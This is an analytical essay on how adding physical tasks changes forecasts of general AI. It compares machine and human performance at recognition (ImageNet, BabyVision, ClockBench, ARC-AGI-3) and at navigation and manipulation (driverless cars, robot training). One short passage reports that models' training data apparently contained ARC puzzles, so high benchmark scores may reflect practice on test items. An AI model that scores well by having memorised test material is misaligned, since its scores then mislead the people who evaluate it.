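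Suppose a forecaster expects a machine to meet the weaker criteria in 2027, pass the two-hour conversation in 2029 and assemble the car in 2030. Her dates for the two questions are three years apart, but dropping the robot requirement would bring the stronger date forward by only one year. If she instead expected a robot to assemble the car in 2028, dropping the requirement would change nothing. Any extra condition also tends to push a date back, because the system has to meet them all. A machine with an even chance of meeting each of two unrelated conditions by 2029 has only a one-in-four chance of meeting both.

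Over the year to October 2026, the median date for the weaker question moved about six weeks earlier, and the median for the stronger question moved more than two and a half years earlier. Forecasters may have become more optimistic about robots or about the conversation test, but the medians don't show which. Metaculus could resolve the stronger question before anyone has seen a robot build the car, based on a developer's credible statement that its system meets the criteria.

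Forecasts for general AI can be late even when the definition doesn't require a body. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires no robotics, yet its median expert gave 2050, two decades later than the Metaculus date for a system that includes a robot. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, gave 2047. Both dates assume that general AI arrives before 2100, which each group's median put at 80 per cent likely. On the same assumption, experts gave a 75 per cent chance of arrival by 2065. Allowing for the 20 per cent chance that general AI doesn't arrive this century, the date by which experts gave it an even chance is closer to 2057.

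The institute's definition is demanding in ways unrelated to physical skill. A single profession that is hard to automate, or a high running cost, would delay the date when a system meets it. The institute also asked when most of its panel would agree that such a system exists, and that agreement may take years.

Forecasts also depend on who is asked. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group of mostly junior AI professionals, half of whom expected high-level machine intelligence, apparently including robotics, by 2030. In 2023, published AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for the same milestone, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). In 2022, researchers had said 2060.

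The wording of a question can matter even more. In the 2023 survey, other researchers estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation, instead of every task. Their median was 2116, which is hard to reconcile with the 2047 median for tasks, because a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. Both questions include physical work, so the 69-year difference comes from the phrasing. It is far larger than any difference between the Metaculus medians.

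Opinion also shifts while a definition stays the same. In early 2020, Metaculus forecasters expected weakly general AI in 2050, but in 2023 they expected it in January 2026, as The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported. The Metaculus question was still open in October 2026.

Recent forecasting errors are a reason to doubt the most distant dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Errors over 18 months are weak evidence about 2050, though. None of these surveys asked the same people the same question with and without the physical tasks, so nobody can yet say how many years a robotics requirement adds.

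### The case for physical tests

One reason to include physical tasks is that much work is physical. OpenAI defines general AI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Jobs that people could do from home account for 46 per cent of US wages, according to the figure Erdil used in his revenue forecast. An AI that could do only those jobs would fall just short of "most". The shortfall is too small to be strong evidence that general AI must do physical work, because an AI could also take over the paperwork that nurses and builders do.

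Companies can avoid the question of whether general AI must see, move and handle things by defining it by the profit it can generate. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed that OpenAI would achieve general AI only when it had systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Software alone could do that. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid the question by stating that their score measures human-level ability and doesn't directly predict automation.

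*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) argues that leaving out physical tasks is unfair. Putting mental work above physical work is a value judgment, and the paper criticises Morris and colleagues for making it without explanation, especially as physical tasks seem no harder to specify. Making a cup of coffee, for example, is easy to specify. A definition that leaves out nursing and cooking also calls a system "general" even if it can't do what many people do for a living. But this is an objection to the label, and a forecaster who wants to know when AI will automate programming still has good reason to leave cooking out.

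A third argument is that concepts depend on bodily experience. *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025) calls embodiment the foundation of general intelligence and argues that machines able to explore and act on their surroundings will be more flexible and robust. Brooks and LeCun make a similar case. *Levels of AGI* also allows that a machine may need a body to acquire the world knowledge that some mental tasks require.

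If an AI needs a body to learn some things, that is a reason to build robots, but not to include physical tasks in the test. An AI that lacked knowledge because it had no body would fail the mental tasks that depend on that knowledge. If it passed all of them, it evidently didn't need the body. A physical test is justified only if written tests miss something that physical tasks, such as cooking, would expose.

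Physical tasks might be harder than written tests to pass with narrow tricks, because a model can do well on a written test by having seen similar questions. A robot making coffee in a stranger's kitchen can't have seen the exact situation in advance, and it may find the mugs in the dishwasher or a lid stuck. Yet narrow tricks can work on physical tasks too. Brooks's can-collecting robot Herbert needed hardly any reasoning, and a company could train a robot on thousands of American kitchens until it made excellent coffee but could do nothing else. Assembling the model Ferrari is even easier to train for narrowly, because developers know the kit in advance and need only one success.

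Making coffee tests general ability only when the kitchen is unfamiliar and the robot hasn't practised for the test, and other tests can meet the same conditions. Burnell and colleagues want examiners to keep their questions private, vary the format and have an independent party check the results. *Physical AI* (2026) similarly requires "physical AGI" to work across different tasks, places and bodies, and to learn what it doesn't know without engineers redesigning it for each task.

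### The case against them

People with severe motor disabilities are the strongest counterexample to any definition of general intelligence that requires movement. Someone paralysed from the neck down can prove theorems, run a company or tell a helper how to make coffee. Nobody concludes that their intelligence is no longer general, so it would be odd to apply a stricter rule to machines.

Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch for a related reason. They want to measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". If a brilliant program drops a cup because its gripper is weak, the failure is poor evidence about the program's ability.

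Weak hardware excuses only some failures. Much of the difficulty Minsky's group had with their block-building robot was in the programs, and squeezing a cup with the right force takes good control as well as good fingers. Letting a person operate the robot remotely helps separate hardware problems from AI problems. If the person can make coffee with it and the AI can't, the hardware is good enough and the problem is in the AI. The Metaculus criteria allow for weak hardware more simply, by assuming that the system has appropriate actuators.

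The example of paralysis shows that a mind can be general without being able to act physically, so physical ability can't be a strict requirement for general AI. But it doesn't show that control of movement isn't part of intelligence. Paralysis often results from damage to the spinal cord or nerves and leaves most of the brain's machinery for movement intact, while an AI that has never learned to control a hand lacks any equivalent. Morris and colleagues could therefore still be right that physical skill makes a system more general.

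A scale can express this better than a yes-or-no rule. *Defining AI Agents* describes a proposal by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel to replace the division into narrow and general systems with five levels based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered. Some robotics researchers use a separate term. *Toward Embodied AGI* (2025) reserves "embodied AGI" for machines that do varied, open-ended tasks in the real world as well as people do, and defines five levels of its own. Separate terms let forecasters give one date for mental work and another for physical work, which is necessary for anyone who expects robots to come last but soon afterwards.

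### Whether perception and movement belong together

The argument from disability applies to perception too. Blind people have general intelligence, yet a machine with the mind of a well-educated blind adult would lose most or all of the 10 points out of 100 that Hendrycks and colleagues assign to vision. If paralysis is a reason to leave out movement, blindness looks like an equally good reason to leave out sight. Burnell and colleagues partly accept this, noting that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently.

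There are still practical reasons to treat seeing and handling differently. A great deal of office work requires reading charts, checking drawings or following what is happening on a screen, and almost none of it requires lifting anything, so an AI that can't see will fail at many jobs that involve no physical labour. Vision is also easier to test fairly. Cameras are cheap and good, so a model that misreads a clear photograph has a problem with interpretation, while a robot may drop a cup because of a mechanical fault in its hand. Examiners can also send the same photograph to every laboratory, but to test handling fairly they would have to supply each one with the same objects and surroundings.

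Although touch is a form of perception, Hendrycks and colleagues leave it out along with motor skills. Burnell and colleagues mention it but don't include it in detail, although they think it could be very useful for cooking or manufacturing. Some kinds of movement do count. Hendrycks and colleagues test how quickly and accurately a system moves a pointer, and the weaker Metaculus question requires a system to steer a character around a game. In practice, these definitions cover what a machine can do through a computer, but not what needs physical contact.

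That boundary is sensible for forecasting remote work, but it is a poor guide to which abilities are mental. Steering a simulated hand requires control, just as steering a game character does, and examiners could test it without buying a robot. The test would show whether a system can plan and correct a movement, though the simulation may model friction and soft materials inaccurately.

Including movement in a framework doesn't guarantee that it will affect the result. Burnell and colleagues compare a system with a sample of adults on each faculty and regard a weakness in any one as proof that the system lacks human generality. But they leave open how to combine the tests within a faculty. If examiners average the tests for generation, which includes movement, a system that writes and speaks very well could score above most people even if it can't move at all. The same system would fail if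 examiners required competence at every part.

Recognition therefore matters to almost any forecast of general AI, including forecasts that leave out robots. Failures at handling objects matter directly only to forecasts that include physical work. They matter to other forecasts only if they are a sign of a weakness in reasoning or learning that would also affect work at a computer.

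## How close machines are to people at recognition

Machines have closed more of the gap in recognition than in navigation or manipulation. In 2010 software often couldn't name the main object in a photograph. Multimodal models, which take in images or video as well as text, can now describe a crowded street in fluent sentences. But in early 2026 most leading models still did worse than the average three-year-old on a short test of picture puzzles.

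### ImageNet and the human-level claims of 2015

The sharp improvement of 2012 came in a yearly competition based on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues introduced in 2009. Entrants trained their programs on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, including some 120 breeds of dog. The programs then had five guesses to name the object in each new photograph. The top-5 error is the share of photographs for which none of the five guesses was right. The table gives the lowest error each year among teams that trained only on the competition's own photographs.

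| Year | Lowest top-5 error (per cent) |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2 |
| 2011 | 25.8 |
| 2012 | 16.4 |
| 2013 | 11.7 |
| 2014 | 6.7 |
| 2015 | 3.6 |

Until 2012 the best teams chose by hand which features of a picture to measure, such as the directions of the edges in each region. Their programs learned only how to turn those measurements into a label. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, instead used a deep network, a neural network with many layers, which also learned which features to measure. Its first layer learned to respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers combined these into more complicated patterns. Training took five or six days on two graphics cards made for video games. With some extra training pictures, the network's error fell to 15.3 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent for the next-best team. Within two years nearly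 all the leading entrants used deep networks.

In February 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft reported an error of 4.94 per cent and claimed to be the first to surpass human-level performance, which they gave as 5.1 per cent. That human figure came from one person, Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford. He practised on 500 photographs and then labelled 1,500 more, at about a minute each, choosing from a list of the 1,000 categories with sample pictures, and got 76 wrong. A second person, who practised on only 100 photographs and labelled 258, had an error of 12 per cent.

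With 1,500 photographs, chance could move Karpathy's score by about one percentage point either way, so the network's 4.94 per cent and his 5.1 per cent are effectively the same result. Many of his mistakes came from confusing similar breeds of dog or forgetting that the list contained the right category, which had little to do with eyesight. A network trained on over a million labelled photographs has a large advantage in such cases. Kaiming He and his colleagues cautioned that their network's result did not mean machines were better than people at recognising objects in general. Another Microsoft network achieved 3.6 per cent later that year, clearly below Karpathy's error, but the comparison was still with one well-practised person on one set of labels.

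### What a matched score left out

Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed in 2019 that these networks often recognised objects differently from people. Their test pictures combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat filled in with elephant skin. When people named either the shape or the texture, they chose the shape about 96 per cent of the time. A standard network trained on ImageNet chose it 22 per cent of the time, so it would usually call the cat an elephant. Texture had been enough to classify most ImageNet photographs correctly, and training had not penalised the network for relying on it.

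Andrei Barbu and colleagues tested networks on unusual views the same year with ObjectNet, a set of 50,000 photographs of household objects. They paid people to photograph the objects at home, in specified rooms and from specified angles, often with the object in an odd position, such as a chair lying on its back. Networks that did well on ImageNet were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on ObjectNet. Photographs on the web mostly show chairs upright and hammers near a workbench, and the networks had learned to depend on that.

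More varied training pictures and larger networks have since removed most of both weaknesses. In 2021 OpenAI's CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned pictures, matched an older network's 76 per cent on ImageNet but scored 72 per cent on ObjectNet, where the older network scored 33. In 2023 a Google network with 22 billion learned values classified pictures by shape rather than texture 87 per cent of the time. These results suggest that the weaknesses came largely from the training and were not a fixed limit of neural networks.

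#### CAPTCHAs

CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors, are a public test of the gap between human and machine recognition. Luis von Ahn and colleagues, who developed the idea, argued in 2003 that a CAPTCHA would be useful whether or not programs could solve it, because it would either keep them out or lead someone to solve a hard problem in AI. In 2014 Google reported that its software could read its own hardest distorted text with 99.8 per cent accuracy. Ten years later researchers at ETH Zurich retrained an existing object detector on Google's picture puzzles, in which visitors pick out squares with traffic lights or buses, and solved every one they attempted. Websites now rely more on signs such as browsing history and less on what the visitor can see.

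### Picture puzzles for children

Once models could name objects, researchers looked for simpler visual skills that naming objects doesn't test. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) took its tasks from developmental tests and textbooks for children under 12. It has 388 questions of 22 types, with a different picture for each question, and leaves out pictures that depend on reading or cultural knowledge. In one question, tangled lines connect a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins, and the model has to match each item to its bin. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview followed the newspaper's line correctly but switched lines at a crossing and swapped the bins for the cup and the apple core.

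Sixteen adults with university degrees took the whole test and averaged 94.1 per cent. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7 per cent. The table gives some of the results as percentages.

| Task | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following curves through crossings | 100 | 83.3 | 55.6 | 0 |
| Mazes | 95.0 | 30.0 | 15.0 | 8.3 |
| Counting stacked blocks, some hidden | 100 | 20.5 | 15.9 | 9.1 |
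| Finding the identical item | 80.0 | 14.7 | 8.8 | 5.9 |
| Logical patterns | 100 | 67.9 | 67.9 | 19.1 |
| All 388 questions | 94.1 | 49.7 | 34.4 | 14.2 |

The models did best on tasks where a rule stated in words helps, such as logical patterns, and worst on tasks that a person would solve by looking. Counting blocks requires some spatial reasoning, because a block at the top of a stack implies hidden blocks underneath.

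The comparison with children is weaker than the one with adults, where the gap is large and doesn't depend on the children's results. Chen and colleagues gave a shortened test of 20 questions to 20 children in each of four age groups, all from one school. Gemini was the only model that consistently scored above the three-year-olds, and it was about 20 points behind the six-year-olds, a difference of about four answers. Some tasks in the full test are also too hard for toddlers, since even the adults got more than a fifth of the questions about unfolding cubes wrong.

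Scores have since risen. In June 2026, LLM Stats' *BabyVision* page, a list of reported results for four models, ranked Kimi K2.6 first with 68.5 per cent. If that is right, the best model had closed more than two-fifths of the gap with adults in about five months. But Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, employs some of the people who wrote the test, and the questions are public, so the score needs an independent check on new pictures.

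### Clocks and charts

ClockBench tests whether AI models can read clock faces, a skill that children learn at school. Its creator, Alek Safar, drew 180 new clocks so that models couldn't have seen them in training. They have 36 different faces, some with Roman numerals, and he wrote 720 questions about them. According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*, five people got 89.1 per cent right, while the best of 11 models got 13.3 per cent.

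Alibaba's Qwen3-VL led a later leaderboard, ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, with 39.4 per cent. By April 2026 GPT-5.4 had the top score, 50.6 per cent, according to *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time* (Agarwal, 2026), which cites Stanford University's AI Index. The human score varied between 89 and 91 per cent across these three reports, so the questions or the scoring may have changed slightly, but not enough to explain the improvement.

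On the clock-reading leaderboard, models that reasoned at length before answering often did worse than those that didn't. Qwen3-VL scored 39.4 per cent in the version that answers directly and 14.4 per cent in the version built to reason first. GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8 per cent, and GPT-5 at high reasoning effort scored 11.1 per cent. These versions may differ in other ways too, and on BabyVision the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL did slightly better than the direct one (22.2 against 19.5 per cent). Still, the clock results are hard to reconcile with the idea that models see the hands correctly and only need more reasoning to tell the time.

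The best evidence on the models of autumn 2026 comes from Chartography, a chart-reading test on Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page. It covers specialised graphics such as contour maps and the survival curves that doctors use. Gemini 4 Argon scored 71.6 per cent, GPT-6 Astra 71 and Claude Opus 5.5 66.3. Surge AI sells training data to AI companies, so it has an interest in showing where models fall short. The page gives no human score, and the questions need professional knowledge as well as good eyesight. At these rates, an office that relied on a model to read such charts would get a wrong answer more than a quarter of the time. *AI #196*, by thezvi, mentions newer models among November's releases, including OpenAI's Astra 6.2 and Google's Gemini Neon.

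### Why models fail at simple pictures

One proposed cause is that models lose detail when they turn a picture into tokens, the units they process. A typical multimodal model cuts the picture into small squares and converts each into a list of numbers. If the picture is 1,120 pixels on each side and each token covers a square of 28 by 28 pixels, the model receives 1,600 tokens, each standing for 784 pixels. When two thin lines cross inside one square, the token may not record which line leaves on which side. Developers often train the part of the model that makes tokens by matching pictures with captions. A caption might mention a bicycle but not the curve of its handlebars, so this training does little to make the model preserve the curve.

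A second cause is that models rely on language. Chen and colleagues think that people match two shapes directly, whereas models describe the shapes in words and compare the descriptions. A description such as "a narrow neck with a bump on the left" fits many shapes. Models have the same problem when they follow a line, because they turn its path into instructions such as "left, then down" and have to choose again at every crossing. A model that chose correctly nine times out of ten would still be on the right line after ten crossings only about a third of the time.

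A model's language ability can also hide weak vision. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which models scored 42.9 per cent on MMMU, a university-level exam with pictures, without being given the pictures. High scores on such exams therefore partly reflect background knowledge and good guessing.

This explanation rests mainly on the reasoning that models write out, which may not reflect how they reached their answers. Chen and colleagues also found evidence against language being the whole cause. They gave image generators 280 of the puzzles and had them draw the solution on the picture instead of answering in words. The best generator, Google's Nano Banana Pro, scored 18.3 per cent, and none of the three they tested solved a single maze. Image generators have weaknesses of their own, so their results aren't directly comparable with those of the other models. But if putting the answer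 into words were the main obstacle, the generators should have done better at drawing a path through a maze.

Reading a clock involves several steps that can fail separately. IPTC (2026), a research centre at the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid, explains that a model has to find the hands, judge which way each one points and convert the angles into a time. *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks*, a post on the blog synthsentience, isolated one failure in the second step. Models read a pointer almost perfectly when it reached the labels around the dial, but accuracy fell sharply when it stopped short, as an hour hand does, because the model had to extend the line in its direction. Lost detail doesn't explain this well, since a short hand can be as thick and clear as a long one.

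Scarce training data is a third cause. People rarely write down which way a clock's hands point or how many blocks a stack contains, because anyone looking can see it. Advertisers tend to set watches to about ten past ten, so photographs of clocks show some times far more often than others. Javier Conde, who worked on a clock-reading study, told IEEE Spectrum (2025) that models need training and testing on varied inputs.

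Making models larger hasn't helped much on its own. On BabyVision, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL scored 14.6 per cent with 4 billion parameters (learned values) and 22.2 per cent with 235 billion, a gain of less than eight points for a model nearly 60 times as large. Successive models from the same companies have improved much faster, so a good part of that improvement probably comes from better data and training, as it did with ObjectNet. This is an inference, because developers seldom publish what they changed.

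### Whether ARC-AGI-3 tests perception or reasoning

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple video games that the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, made to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) states that the main difficulty should be reasoning, not perception. A low score therefore may not belong with the failures on clocks and mazes, even though the games look visual and people find them fairly easy.

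Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press a few keys or select a cell, and nothing moves until the player acts. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to work them out by trying things. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers avoided letters, numbers and pictures of real objects, so that players need only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity.

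The score for each level is the number of actions a fairly good human player took, divided by the number the system took, and then squared. If the person needed 10 actions and the system 100, the system earns (10/100)<sup>2</sup>, or 1 per cent. Harder levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth a fifteenth of the total, so a system that completed just the first level of every game, in as few actions as the human player, would score about 6.7 per cent. At the launch in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent, so it was failing most of the introductory levels or taking far more actions on them than people did.

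People, by contrast, can solve 100 per cent of the games, in the sense that some people can solve each one. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. An average person would not necessarily solve them all.

The best evidence that perception wasn't the obstacle comes from changing only the software around a model, known as a harness. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero without a harness and 97.1 per cent with one that researchers had built using other games. The model could evidently perceive the grid well enough to play. In another game it scored zero either way, so the harness supplied a strategy that suited only some games.

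Memory also made a large difference. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when it could access its earlier reasoning and condense long histories, with no change to how it saw the grid. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 playthroughs and found that models often understood an action's local effect but drew the wrong conclusion about how the game worked.

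The ARC tests still involve some perception. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests, argues that they require both perception and abstraction, because a player has to find the structure in an unlabelled grid. ARC Prize reported in July that the team that won the first prize for open entries let its model view the board as a picture, as a grid of characters and through a tool that picks out regions. But the grid removes most of what makes ordinary vision hard, because every cell has an exact colour and there are no shadows, glare or changes of viewpoint. A model that masters the grid may therefore still misread a clock.

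The score was under 1 per cent six months before GPT-6 Astra raised it in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent on the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep, and 99.9 per cent on a second harness, which preserves its internal reasoning between turns and condenses long histories. Rival developers can't use the second harness, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, so the first figure is fairer for comparing companies.

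Astra's method also fits the view that ARC-AGI-3 mainly tests reasoning. Astra turned each unfamiliar game into logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the pieces and plan its moves. In effect, it translated the picture into symbols and then solved a formal problem, a kind of work machines have been good at since the 1950s.

### What passing a test has shown

Passing a recognition test can mean very little if the system was built just for that test. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million parameters that solved about 76 per cent of the public tasks in the first ARC test, a score Cognizant compares to those of far larger reasoning models. Researchers trained it from scratch on ARC puzzles, and training and testing took about four hours in total on one H100 chip. The network can't read a sentence or recognise a cat. It solved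 about 17 per cent of the tasks on ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format but needs more steps of reasoning.

General-purpose models may also have been trained on ARC puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think, when given grids of plain numbers, correctly called 3 green and 6 magenta. The instructions hadn't mentioned ARC or its colour code, so the model's training data probably included many ARC puzzles. Developers can also generate millions of similar puzzles and train models on the solutions, so a high score may reflect practice more than an ability to learn new things.

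The 2012 ImageNet network was also narrow, since it could only sort photographs into 1,000 categories. But its success led to broader progress, because researchers found that deep networks trained on graphics cards also worked for speech, translation and eventually today's multimodal models. They had to try the method on other problems to learn this, because the ImageNet score couldn't show it. Von Ahn's argument about CAPTCHAs needs the same qualification, since a program that breaks one solves a problem in AI, but perhaps a small one.

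Astra's result is better evidence of general progress than Cognizant's because the same model does well at unrelated work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and leading results in software engineering and computer use. These are OpenAI's own claims. According to Live Science, ARC Prize itself says that a near-perfect score doesn't prove general AI, because closed puzzles with fixed rules leave out the open-ended complexity of the real world. The score also doesn't show that Astra sees as well as a person.

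The models that couldn't count a stack of blocks in January 2026 were already doing well on advanced mathematics exams. Weak recognition evidently hadn't prevented strong abstract reasoning, so recognition ability is a poor measure of progress in such reasoning. It is a better indicator of how much office work AI can take over.

The scores have been an equally poor basis for predicting when machines will match people. On ARC-AGI-3, a gap of nearly 100 points mostly closed within six months. But ten years after the claims of human-level performance in 2015, leading models still failed to follow a line past the point where it crossed another.

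## How close robots are to people at navigation and manipulation

Robots are much closer to people at getting around than at using their hands. In five American metropolitan areas, driverless taxis now have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. In the best-known recent test of household chores, robots succeeded about half the time, after several hours of training for each chore.

### From the Stanford Cart to the desert races

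Moravec's cart at Stanford took ten to fifteen minutes to travel each metre. Before each move, it stopped, took nine pictures from points along a short rail, and used the shifts between pictures to calculate how far away objects were. It then planned a path and rolled a metre. His thesis describes several successful indoor runs of about 20 metres (his later essays say 30), each taking about five hours. A person walks 20 metres in fifteen seconds. Outdoors, the cart avoided two obstacles and hit a third, partly because the shadows moved while the computer was still processing the pictures.

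In 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $1 million for the first driverless vehicle to finish a 142-mile course in the Mojave Desert. Fifteen vehicles started and none finished. The best, from Carnegie Mellon University, covered 7.4 miles before it got stuck on a bank. DARPA doubled the prize for a 132-mile race in October 2005, and five of the 23 vehicles finished. Stanford's entry, a Volkswagen called Stanley, won in just under seven hours, averaging 19 miles an hour.

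Computers became perhaps twice as fast in the 19 months between the races, while the longest distance driven grew almost eighteenfold. Most of the improvement therefore came from better software and more testing. Stanley's lasers could find smooth ground only a short way ahead, which was not far enough for driving at high speed. Its software learned what that ground looked like in camera images, then searched the images for similar ground farther ahead.

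The desert races left out much of what makes driving hard, because DARPA gave every team the route as a list of GPS coordinates and there was no ordinary traffic. A third contest in 2007 added other cars and junctions in a mock town on a closed air base, and six of eleven vehicles finished. Google hired leading members of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams and started a project in 2009. By the end of 2010 its cars had completed ten difficult routes of 100 miles each without human help.

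### Driverless taxis in 2026

That project became Waymo, which now runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. It had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and reportedly planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). It operates in 15 markets and gives more than 500,000 paid rides a week, ten times as many as in May 2024 (UA.News, *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*). Many of these rides are in California, where Waymo gave about 357,000 a week in September, according to the state regulator's data, although nearly half the miles were driven without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

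Waymo has compared its cars with human drivers over 270 million miles in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, up to June 2026. It found that its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes that injured someone, whoever was at fault, and 95 per cent fewer that caused serious injury or death. It estimates that the cars avoided 841 injury crashes, which implies that they had about 185 and that people driving the same distance would have had about 1,025. That is one injury crash every 1.5 million miles for the cars and one every 260,000 miles for people.

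Waymo calculated these figures itself, but the research has passed peer review and the company reports its crashes to federal safety authorities (Quartz, 2026). Quartz also reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand. The human average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a careful driver would be harder to beat. Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so we would expect only about three in 270 million.

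Waymo's cars still get help from people. When the software has low confidence about a situation, it sends a question to a remote assistant and can accept or reject the answer. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty at any time in February 2026, for 3,000 cars giving over 400,000 rides a week. That is one assistant for every 43 cars, and less than two minutes of an assistant's time per ride, including time spent waiting for questions. Waymo also told a US senator that assistants don't steer or drive the cars, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. In rare cases, some US staff may prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 miles an hour, but this had happened only in training. Two minutes a ride is far too little for people to be doing the driving, though it doesn't show how often the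 cars would get stuck without help.

Waymo's cars also fail in situations that people find easy. Some have slowed or stopped for school buses with flashing red lights and then driven past. Schools in Austin documented 19 violations. Waymo installed a software fix in late 2025, but most of the incidents the US road safety regulator has examined happened afterwards, and in November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix worked, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* describes a January case in which the car asked a remote assistant for help and the assistant wrongly confirmed that no children were present.

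Head Topics also reports that Waymo cars drove into closed construction zones at least 13 times in five weeks, and that one entered floodwater in San Antonio after detecting that it might be too deep. During a San Francisco blackout in December 2025, cars stalled at dark traffic lights and held up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes. Staff had to retrieve at least 63 of the cars by hand. Waymo said at the time that too many cars had sent requests for help at once.

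A new driver needs to hear the rule about school buses only once. Self-driving cars have an excellent average record despite their odd failures because most injury crashes come from lapses of attention and judgment in ordinary traffic. A system that monitors the road constantly avoids those crashes even if it handles floods badly.

### Why a working car took so long to become a taxi

Google's cars could drive 100-mile routes in 2010, but the public couldn't hail a car with nobody at the wheel until 2020, in the suburbs of Phoenix. These rides opened to everyone in San Francisco in 2024.

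In a demonstration of a self-driving car, engineers choose the route and a person sits ready to take over. A car with no driver has to handle events that happen once in 100,000 miles, and its developers have to drive about that far to encounter each one. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the car has fewer injury crashes than people do, a company needs it to drive about 780,000 miles without an injury crash, three times the average distance between such crashes for human drivers. Any large change to the software then makes that result less certain.

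Self-driving cars build up experience faster once a service is running. Kothari writes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Waymo took ten years to cover its first 10 million miles and one year to cover the next 10 million. By February 2026, Waymo's cars were covering that distance every two and a half weeks.

Some of the delay comes from missing regulations rather than driving ability. Waymo can sometimes go from mapping a city to selling rides within months, but it takes much longer where the city or state has no rules on driverless taxis, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026). The year a city gets driverless taxis is therefore a late and unreliable sign of when machines became able to drive there.

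Legged robots are still mostly at the demonstration stage. Scientific American reported that more than 100 teams entered humanoids in a 2026 race in Beijing, but only 38 per cent of the entries ran autonomously, and people piloted the rest remotely. Although all of them had rehearsed the course, the robot that attracted most attention crashed into a barricade, and its handlers had to stand it up. Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids' rapid progress* (2026) reported that humanoids at another contest that summer broke sprinting records but struggled to hammer nails.

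### How a robot learns a chore

Much of the recent progress in manipulation comes from robot foundation models. These are large models, trained on data from many robots and tasks, that turn camera images and instructions into movements. Developers usually start with a multimodal model already trained on text and pictures from the web. Such a model can recognise a teapot and describe how people use it, but it has not been trained to lift one.

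To provide that experience, people operate robots remotely, often by moving a second pair of robotic arms whose movements the robot copies. A computer records the camera images, the joint positions and the operator's next movements. Training then adjusts the model until it produces movements like the recorded ones when given the images and an instruction such as "fold the shirt".

The San Francisco company Physical Intelligence released an early model of this kind, called π0, in 2024. It plans up to 50 small movements at a time by starting with random numbers and improving them in ten steps. To teach it how, the developers mix a recorded sequence of movements *A* with random noise *N*:

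mixture = *t* × *A* + (1 − *t*) × *N*, where *t* is between 0 and 1.

The model takes the mixture and the camera images as input and is trained to predict *A* − *N*, the direction from the noise to the recording. When the robot is working, the model starts from pure noise, at *t* = 0, and moves a tenth of the way in the predicted direction at each step. The method suits chores with several good solutions. If half the demonstrators pick up the left cup and half the right one, a model that learned the average would reach between them. This model can reach for either cup, depending on the noise it starts from.

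Fine-tuning repeats the training on one new task, with a few hours of demonstrations instead of thousands. If a robot trained to copy demonstrations drifts a centimetre from the demonstrated path, it sees a scene that no demonstration contained, so its next movement is likely to be worse. Developers can reduce this well-known problem by letting the robot practise and reinforcing the attempts that go well.

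### The Robot Olympics

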